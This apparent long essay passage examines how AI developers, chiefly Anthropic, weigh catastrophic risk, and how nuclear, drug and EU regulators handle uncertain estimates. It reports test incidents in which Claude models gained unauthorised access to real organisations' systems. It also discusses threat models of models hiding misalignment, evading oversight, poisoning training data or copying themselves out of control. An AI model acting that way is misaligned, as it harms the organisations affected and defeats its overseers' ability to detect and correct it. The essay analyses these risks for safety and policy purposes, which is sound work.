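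The honesty defence is convincing up to a point, because a pledge that nobody expects a company to keep gives false comfort. The influence defence is weaker. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If its example has that much influence, a weaker policy should spread too, as Williams and Freund fear. Anthropic needs to weigh this harm against the benefit of staying competitive.

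### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's argument from benefit relies on the same claim about staying competitive. In February it concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. It said this work included promoting especially useful applications, making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and informing the public and policymakers about AI. Its examples included discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for non-profit organisations, methods for aligning models that other developers now use, and tools for searching scientific literature that more than 10,000 scientists had used in 28 days.

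Anthropic counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. This is the right approach for a company that also compares its risks with its rivals', because a rival's model that would give an attacker the same dangerous help would probably also give a scientist much of the same useful help.

Anthropic did not estimate the size of any of these benefits, even as a range. The number of scientists using a tool shows how widely it is used, but the benefit is only what they achieved with it that they could not have achieved with another tool, which might be large or close to nothing.

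A rough calculation shows how much the missing figures matter. In August, Anthropic's estimates of the risk from novel weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If such an event would kill ten million people and, for simplicity, Anthropic's models were responsible for all of that risk, the expected loss would be between 500 and 200,000 lives per decade. A benefit equivalent to saving 20,000 lives would be 40 times the expected loss at the low end of the range and a tenth of it at the high end. Whether the company passes its own test could therefore depend on which end is closer to the truth, and novel weapons are only one of the four risks it assesses.

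The effect on the pace of AI development is even harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledged that it might speed up other developers, who could learn from its methods, train their models on Claude's answers, or attract more investment because of Anthropic's commercial success. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic thought faster progress might also help democracies keep their lead, or bring about advanced AI while computing hardware is still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly progress could accelerate. The company could not say whether acceleration was good or bad overall, and called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk.

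The uncertain effect of acceleration leaves a serious gap in a cost-benefit test. If the direct benefits exceed the direct risks by 10 units, and the effect of acceleration could be anything from a loss of 30 to a gain of 30, nobody knows whether the total is positive. Anthropic could close the gap only by showing that the effect is small or probably beneficial. Both the claimed benefits and the acceleration come from staying at the frontier, so the company can't have one without the other.

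Critics doubt that the effect is small. Mowshowitz recounts a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including strict biological filters and support for export controls. Both lists are relevant, but neither provides a way to weigh one set of effects against the other.

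Webull reports that Anthropic reached the same favourable verdict in August. By then the company had raised three of its four risk ratings, including the one for misaligned models, which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cyber tests. The verdict may still have been right if the benefits had been far larger than the risks in February. Without figures for either, readers can't tell whether the benefits still exceeded the risks in August, or by how much.

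### Who bears the risk, and who judges the benefit

The benefits of deploying an AI system can outweigh the risks for society as a whole while some people lose a great deal. Customers, scientists and patients may gain from Anthropic's models, and its owners do gain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the company raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement about its risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks write. A catastrophe would also harm people who have never used Claude or agreed to the risk.

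The people who make the final judgement work for the company, and the main benefit they weigh is that company's survival as a frontier developer. They may judge this honestly, but few people are well placed to assess whether their own employer's existence makes the world better off.

Outside reviews have so far concentrated on the risks. METR reviewed the August Risk Report's sections on automated research and misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a whole report, but Mowshowitz noted in his commentary that it had not done so for the August one.

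### How medicines regulators weigh uncertain benefits

Medicines regulators also weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain harms in a single assessment. For each drug, American regulators consider how serious the illness is, what other treatments exist, what the drug's benefits and risks are, and how doctors could manage those risks. They record the evidence and uncertainty for each of these. European regulators list a drug's main good and bad effects in one table, noting the size and uncertainty of each.

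One example is natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that American regulators approved in 2004. Its makers withdrew it a few months later after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In the main trial, 17 per cent of patients on the drug had a lasting increase in disability within two years, compared with 29 per cent on a placebo. A safety review found three infections among about 3,100 patients, or roughly 1 in 1,000, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

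For every 1,000 patients, the drug spared about 120 from worse disability and caused about one infection, or perhaps three. Somebody still had to decide how much disability the drug would need to prevent to justify one probable death, but they could see from these figures what they were weighing. Regulators allowed the drug back on the market in 2006 under a programme that required doctors and patients to register. Later follow-up showed that some long-term users faced around ten times the risk originally estimated, and doctors could then test patients and warn those most at risk.

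The maker of natalizumab had to show a benefit from the drug itself. It could not have won approval by arguing, much as Anthropic does, that revenue would keep it in business to do valuable research. Regulators accept weaker evidence when an illness is serious and has no good treatment, usually on condition that the company runs further trials. By that standard, weaker evidence is less acceptable for a new AI model when competing models already offer most of the same benefits.

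The comparison with natalizumab has limits, because patients accepted the drug's risk in return for a benefit to themselves and could refuse it. A trial with a few thousand patients could also detect a harm that affects one in 1,000, while no trial can measure the chance of a global catastrophe. AI developers therefore can't measure harm the way drug regulators do, but they could use the regulators' method for measuring benefit. For example, Anthropic could randomly assign research teams to use either Claude or a rival's model and report how much more the teams with Claude achieved, with an interval around the estimate.

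## How far the whole argument can be trusted

Doctors learned from follow-up studies that their first risk estimate for natalizumab had been too low for some patients. Nobody can correct an estimate of catastrophic AI risk that way, because the evidence would have to come from a catastrophe. Readers have to judge a low estimate by the argument behind it, and that argument may contain a mistake that the error bars don't account for.

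### The chance that the argument is flawed

In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might threaten humanity, and scientific reports put the risk extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the case to examine a general problem. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated that chance on condition that the expert's own argument is sound. The chance of a hidden flaw in the argument may be far larger than one in a billion. The full probability has to include both cases:

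P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of harm if it is. The reader's estimate is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possible flaw, so the developer could refine its own figure all the way down to zero and hardly change the total.

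A figure of 1 per cent is probably too low for a developer's risk report. Journals formally retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is a lower bound on serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. Simple slips are more common. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11 per cent of statistical results. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and a risk report has many more steps than a dose calculation.

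Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. With invented values of 99, 95 and 99 per cent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 93 per cent. That leaves about a 7 per cent chance of a flaw, even though each part is at least 95 per cent likely to be right.

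Extra doubt could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. If the developer had claimed a 10 per cent risk, the same two doubts would reduce it to 9.9 per cent. The correction goes upwards here only because the claimed risk is so small that almost any other value would be higher. It therefore matters most for low risk ratings, which developers most like to report. In August, Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Someone who believed the argument for the lowest figure, but saw a 5 per cent chance that it was flawed and the highest figure was right, should put the risk at about 1 in 950.

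One objection to this reasoning is that every argument could be flawed, so it would forbid anything with a frightening enough worst case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on assessing risk in public debates, answers a similar objection by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. A developer can also reduce the doubt with a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and either one would justify the figure of one in a million, the total in the example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, as with safeguards that share a cause of failure, the total falls only to about 2.1 in a million.

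### Laying the argument out

A flaw is easier to find when the developer states each step separately, which is the purpose of a safety case. Anthropic's February argument on novel weapons fits the form:

| Part | Novel weapons, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Opus 4.6 can't give a well-resourced team substantial help |
| Argument | Designing a new weapon is harder than planning a known one, and the model did badly at the easier task |
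| Evidence | Plans made with its help averaged 5.6 critical failures, against a limit of 1.8 |
| Scope | Biological work, by people who can't retrain the model |

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that the argument could fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as a credible report that a team had used Opus 4.6 to design a working weapon. Others cast doubt on the evidence, such as careless grading of the plans. The most easily overlooked defeaters are reasons that sound evidence might not support the claim. For example, a real team could correct its plan in the laboratory.

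Eliminative argumentation measures confidence by how many of the known defeaters the engineers have dealt with, such as seven out of ten. The count is a useful record of work done, but it isn't a probability. The remaining three could be the serious ones, and the count leaves out defeaters nobody thought of.

Another method gives each step a probability. An argument with five steps, each 95 per cent likely to hold, has a 77 per cent chance of being sound if the steps are independent. If all five rest on one shared assumption, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent, but all five fail if that assumption is wrong. A reviewer should therefore look first for assumptions that support several steps.

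### What safety engineers object to

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in a 2024 paper, which proposed four arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer can control it, it is trustworthy, or, eventually, credible AI advisers vouch for it. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority the same year, and its researchers have written templates that build on the paper.

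Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. They point out that the argument for using safety cases in AI rests on their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record gives no reason for confidence in AI safety cases if developers don't adopt the techniques behind it.

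Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In industries such as aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and rely on the developer having found no serious problem in tests. Engineers do test aircraft, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of the decisions they made throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues also found a template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument to connect them. Without a written argument, it is hard to spot a defeater that breaks the link.

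Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues, however, see collecting evidence about risks throughout development as the purpose of a safety case.

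The criticism is strong, and Anthropic's contractor platforms illustrate it. A safety case covering a system's whole life would have included every place people could reach the models, while one about a single model's tests would not have revealed the missing classifiers. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because aeronautical engineers understand why a wing holds, while AI developers can't yet explain which training decisions make a model behave well. They would have to rely heavily on tests even if they began the safety case on the first day.

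I find their objection to "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, less persuasive.

Clymer and colleagues proposed using risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them. Even so, asking a separate team to argue that a system is dangerous is a practical way to find defeaters, meaning reasons the safety argument might fail.

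In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. This would answer part of the complaint about timing, because the developer could still change the training. It would also make the safety case harder to argue, because the developer can test a partly trained model but has to extrapolate to the finished one. The larger the extrapolation, the greater the chance of a flaw. Requiring a new case after each short stage of training would keep each extrapolation small. The requirement would still achieve little if the developer alone decided whether its case was good enough.

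### Anthropic's eight claims on misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually explicit argument of this kind. It addresses the risk that a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation would act in ways that lead to catastrophe. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and the more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. An earlier argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March, rested on four general claims. The new one has eight, which Mowshowitz sets out in his commentary:

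| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence than Claim 3 |
| 5 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
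| 6 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The threat modelling covers enough | "Sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose | Low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to get around oversight without Anthropic noticing. Pervasive misalignment appears in many situations, so tests should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

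Anthropic adds up the risk from known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. This structure is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so all the doubt is about the ratings.

### What the words can and can't support

Phrases such as "very unlikely" have no fixed numerical meaning. American intelligence analysts use it for probabilities of 5 to 20 per cent, and the United Nations' climate panel uses it for anything up to 10 per cent. Mowshowitz doesn't think "low" or "very low" risk has a strict definition either, which leaves the conclusion partly to intuition.

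To see how much this matters, take pervasive misalignment. Suppose "very unlikely" means between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means that mitigation fails between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. The chance that such misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is then between

0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 1 in 20

Both ends of the range are fair readings of the same words, and they differ by a factor of 250. Neither end includes the amount of harm, which has no separate rating among the eight claims in this case.

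Readers can still draw some conclusions from knowing that "very low" is less than "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low". Mowshowitz makes this point against Anthropic's statement that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Anthropic might reply that by "low" in Claim 8 it only meant low enough to leave out of the analysis, but nobody can check this without definitions. But this ranking doesn't limit how high the total can be. If "very low" means below 1 in 1,000, three "very low" risks could add up to almost 3 in 1,000, which might count as "low".

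The larger problem is that the claims depend on one another. Much of the evidence for Claims 3 to 6 is that Anthropic has looked for dangerous misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and that it might be wrong about Claim 1.

Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose Claim 1 has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 0.1 per cent and mitigation fails 20 per cent of the time. If it is false, the figures are 10 per cent and 90 per cent. The chance of unmitigated pervasive misalignment is

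0.95 × 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0047

About 96 per cent of this comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give about 0.0014, less than a third of the right answer. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 for much the same reason, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and is therefore unlikely to have mitigated it.

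Claim 7 of the argument allows for completeness uncertainty. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but doubts that ruling out these eight pathways rules out all others. Anthropic chose the pathways and prepared for them, so its success against them is weak evidence about threats it didn't list. He compares this with machine learning, where developers test a model on examples held out of its training. The argument's scope also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, although he thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

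### Why the rating rose

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February. In April, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating had risen to "low", which Anthropic later attributed to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem until events at OpenAI prompted the search, and he asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse.

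How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely Anthropic would be to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of some severe misalignment before anyone looks. If Anthropic would notice it nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.5 per cent. If Anthropic would notice it only half the time, finding nothing lowers it only to 2.6 per cent.

The argument weakened further in August, when Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the February rating of "very low" didn't take it into account. The four incidents are evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice such incidents, on which most of the eight claims rely. None of them was a catastrophe, and a model that oversteps in a test may be very far from one that would sabotage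 a government.

Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but it did so at the end of the argument, where it concluded that the claims supported "very low" and then chose "low" out of caution. Identifying the claims that the incidents had weakened and rating those again would have been more informative. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments, so he came away slightly less confident that the risk was low and would be inclined to call it "medium".

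### Do safety frameworks imply too much confidence?

Some critics think the problem starts with the frameworks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five companies' frameworks as of March 2025. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, but under their own names. They compare developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. The frameworks help developers avoid the mines they can detect, and a few also support better detectors, but almost nothing in them allows for mines that nobody can detect yet.

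Collman and colleagues use persuasion as one of their examples. Anthropic promised in its framework to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. It also acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because it didn't understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. They also add missing qualifiers to the companies' sentences to show how often the companies present an assessment as a fact. For example, a safeguard that "is appropriate" becomes one that "we believe" is appropriate.

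They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, including a figure for risks nobody has identified, even if it is a guess. Developers usually answer that they can test for capabilities but can't yet estimate such risks reliably. In August, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research were difficult to assess and that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

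Large uncertainty is a better reason to publish a wide range than to publish nothing. If half of Anthropic's experts thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 and half thought it was 1 in 10, Anthropic could publish their average, about 5 per cent, along with the disagreement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. Collman and colleagues expect people to call any published number wrong, and see that as largely the point of publishing it, since others could then correct it.

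Anthropic has since addressed some of this criticism. It gave figures for novel weapons, and in Claim 7 it at least argued that its list of pathways was long enough. But it still gives no figure for misalignment or for threats outside the list. A developer could begin to estimate the risk from unlisted threats by publishing its list of pathways each year and later counting how many incidents followed a pathway that wasn't on it.

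Collman and colleagues have weaker support for their suspicion that an honest estimate of the total risk would be unacceptably high. The gaps they found show that the frameworks don't justify confidence in a low risk, but a missing estimate doesn't show how large the risk is.

### What outside reviewers add

Outside reviewers can look for defeaters that a developer's own staff have missed or have reasons to overlook. They can also see evidence that the public can't. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an internal review of its report, some results of its monitoring for faster research, details of the staff survey, and five passages it had removed from the public version. Anthropic (2025) had earlier given METR all the text redacted from a pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

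Preparing for a review can be as useful as the review itself. Anthropic found the transcripts behind the fourth cyber incident while gathering files for METR. A METR staff member also attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

In the formula for flawed arguments, a review that only checks the developer's reasoning lowers the chance of a flaw, but it can miss the same problems the developer missed. For example, neither side can examine activity that wasn't logged. Reviewers add a partly independent argument when they collect their own evidence, as METR did by running its own evaluations of Opus 4.6.

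When reviewers are given confidential evidence, readers have to take their word for what it shows. The review teams can also be small, and a few reviewers with limited time have to choose which steps to check. Three people signed METR's review of the misalignment section of a 186-page report.

The developer also has a lot of control over whether a review happens. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires one only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic selects the reviewers, although since April it has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the selection.

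A veto over publication can mislead readers even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks two of those three. Readers then see one unfavourable review out of eight and think the record is much better than it is. METR has published serious criticisms of Anthropic, so the veto hasn't stopped all unfavourable findings from appearing, but readers can't tell how many reviews were blocked.

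In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings on the cyber incidents in full, and by what date. They could ask because Anthropic had already said that METR was investigating. If reviewers announced every review before starting it, a veto on publication would at least be visible.

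## What regulators can require

A regulator with legal powers can demand a developer's evidence and decide beforehand what it must include, whereas members of Congress could only ask Anthropic for METR's findings. American nuclear regulators have set such requirements since the 1990s for accidents that happen too rarely to estimate their frequency from past cases.

### Limits, key assumptions and margins

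The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. An operator that wants to change something its licence covers, such as how often it tests a valve, can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment calculates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how to do this. Operators may use another method if they can justify it.

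The guide has limits on how much a change may add to the risk:

| Calculated increase in core damage, per reactor per year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the request, normally without needing the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

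Operators have to compare the mean with these limits, so they can't meet them by using the median instead. The NRC treats the limits as approximate, and its staff examine a request more closely as the result approaches a limit.

The operator must also identify its key assumptions, those that could change the decision. It then looks for reasonable alternatives that would make the result worse, and either reruns the calculation with them or explains why they don't apply. An alternative is reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's.

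For example, engineers disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Suppose an operator calculates a risk increase of 0.5 in a million with one model of the seals, but an equally respected model gives 3 in a million. The second figure is in a stricter band, so the operator would have to either show that the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 or reduce the increase.

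*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out a longer procedure for the same task. The analyst deals first with what the assessment leaves out, then with uncertain parameter values, and then with uncertainty about the model's structure. If the result still isn't convincing, the operator can redefine the proposed change, refine the analysis, or add compensating measures and monitoring.

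A margin between the calculated risk and the limit helps account for hazards that the calculation omits. If the calculated risk is far below the limit, the operator may only need to argue in words that the missing hazards are small. If it is close to the limit, the operator needs a much more convincing argument and perhaps a further calculation. The NRC also lets operators avoid having to make this argument by designing the change so that it doesn't affect anything outside the analysis.

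When uncertainty is high, the NRC expects operators to introduce a change slowly and monitor the equipment. Under its guide, operators generally treat a component as important to safety unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. This resembles the precautionary rule that Anthropic and OpenAI have used for dangerous capabilities.

### Why a low number can't replace a barrier

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires an operator that removes a safeguard to preserve defence in depth, even if the operator calculates that the removal would barely increase the risk. The commission does not accept that calculation as the only evidence that defence in depth is preserved.

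A risk assessment covers only the failures that engineers have thought of, a limitation called completeness uncertainty. Defence in depth also protects against failures they haven't thought of. A low calculated risk is therefore weak evidence that a barrier is unnecessary, because the calculation may omit accidents that the barrier would stop.

Suppose an operator calculates that removing the third of three barriers would raise the risk from 1 to 2 in a million per year. Suppose also that an accident nobody has listed gets past the first two barriers once in 10,000 years, and that the third barrier would stop it nine times in ten. Removing the third barrier raises the risk from this accident from 10 to 100 in a million per year, so the true total increase is 91 in a million rather than the calculated 1.

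The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let operators drop measures that do little to reduce overall risk. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry.

Operators have to consider seven aspects of defence in depth, and two are especially relevant to AI. The first is common-cause failure, where the operator has to check whether a change introduces a new shared cause of failure or weakens an existing protection against one. The second is relying too heavily on procedures, such as training and inspections, to make up for weaker equipment. Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have failed both checks, because one setting disabled two safeguards and left the vendors' vetting as the main protection.

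### What carries over to AI

Drouin and colleagues wrote their detailed guidance for reactors but noted that the broad principles could apply to other kinds of facility. The procedure transfers to AI better than the numerical limits do, because AI developers lack the long failure records that nuclear engineers have. A developer that claimed to meet a limit of one in a million could not support the claim with evidence.

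Another difference is that Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant that already has a licence, and the NRC presumes that the existing plant has adequate defence in depth. A new frontier model has no licensed predecessor. A regulator could compare it with an earlier model, but small increases in risk could then add up over a series of models, as in the example of ten developers who each add 10 per cent. The NRC tracks the cumulative effect of changes, and an AI regulator could do the same across a developer's releases.

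The test for a reasonable alternative relies on experts broadly agreeing about which models are credible, and AI experts often disagree. A developer could therefore reject any unwelcome assumption as not widely accepted, so the regulator would have to name some of the alternatives itself.

For known weapons, one alternative is that a non-expert needs only a single session with the model. Anthropic raised this possibility in February 2026 but did not publish a separate rating for it. A rule like the NRC's would have required Anthropic either to show that its rating still held in that case or to add protection.

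The lack of operating history strengthens the case for defence in depth. The NRC keeps extra barriers because the nuclear industry still gets surprises after decades of experience, and AI developers have had several within months, including the contractor platforms and the attack on Hugging Face. The physical independence of a reactor's barriers is harder to copy. A steel and concrete containment building doesn't fail for the same reasons as a fuel rod, but if a regulator required three AI monitors, they might be versions of the same model and share its flaws.

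### The European Union's acceptance test

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Commitment 4 of the safety chapter covers the decision to go ahead, and comes closer to the nuclear approach than the American laws discussed below do.

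Measure 4.1 requires a provider to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also justify how using these tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For some less familiar risks, it can use other criteria.

The requirement for an unreached tier matters once a model reaches the top of a developer's scale. Astra has reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level. If OpenAI used the same scale under the Code, it would have to add a higher level and explain what safeguards that level needs.

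The provider must also apply a safety margin that takes account of three sources of error:

- The risk itself may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because of weak elicitation or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

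This is a good list. The contractor platforms are an example of deactivated safeguards. The clause on past accuracy would give Anthropic a reason to widen its margins, because the company has had to raise its February rating for known weapons and later found a cyber incident that its first search had missed.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. The AI Office's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Suppose two providers both set a tier at a time horizon of 24 hours, and METR estimates each one's model at 12 hours. With a margin of 1.5, the first provider's working limit is 16 hours and its model passes, while a margin of 5 gives the second a limit of about 5 hours and its model fails. The larger margin would be easier to defend because METR's intervals are very wide at that length, but either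 provider could call its choice appropriate.

The Code also lets providers choose how to express risk estimates. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a probability distribution. Anthropic's "low, but with substantial uncertainty" might therefore be acceptable, even though nobody can calculate a margin from it.

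Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the provider can foresee that they soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment before going further.

The provider has to explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In safety-case terms, these conditions are defeaters. The provider has to update the report if one of them occurs, and generally every six months anyway for its most capable models. The requirement to list these conditions is probably the most useful clause in the Code for uncertain estimates, because it works even when nobody can put a number on the risk.

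The requirements for safeguards are less exact. The AI Office's Code calls for deeper testing of a safeguard the more the decision depends on it, and the tests have to include deliberate attacks. Providers also have to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. Nothing explicitly requires them to test all the safeguards together. A regulator could reasonably argue that a provider has to do so if its case depends on the combined effect of several safeguards, but an explicit requirement would be better.

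### What binds in Europe

The AI Act is binding, but the Code is voluntary. The Act does not mention a safety margin. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. In return they get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta refused. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. The AI Office does not treat adherence to the Code as conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

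A provider that hasn't signed the Code therefore doesn't have to use the Code's margin, but it still has to show that it has assessed and reduced the risks. If it ignored weak elicitation, the Commission could question whether it had assessed and reduced them.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP, enforcement began one year after that date for new models and begins two years after it for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

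By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. Their effect depends largely on whether it asks providers to justify the size of their margins or only checks that they have them.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses outside reviewers. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.

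SB 53 does not require error ranges, a safety margin or a minimum standard of evidence for safeguards. A developer could comply by publishing a framework that compares its median hazard estimate with its limit, and then following that framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a confident rating while hiding serious doubts might break this rule, so the rule gives developers some reason to disclose uncertainty. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

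New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law specifies how developers should express or allow for uncertainty.

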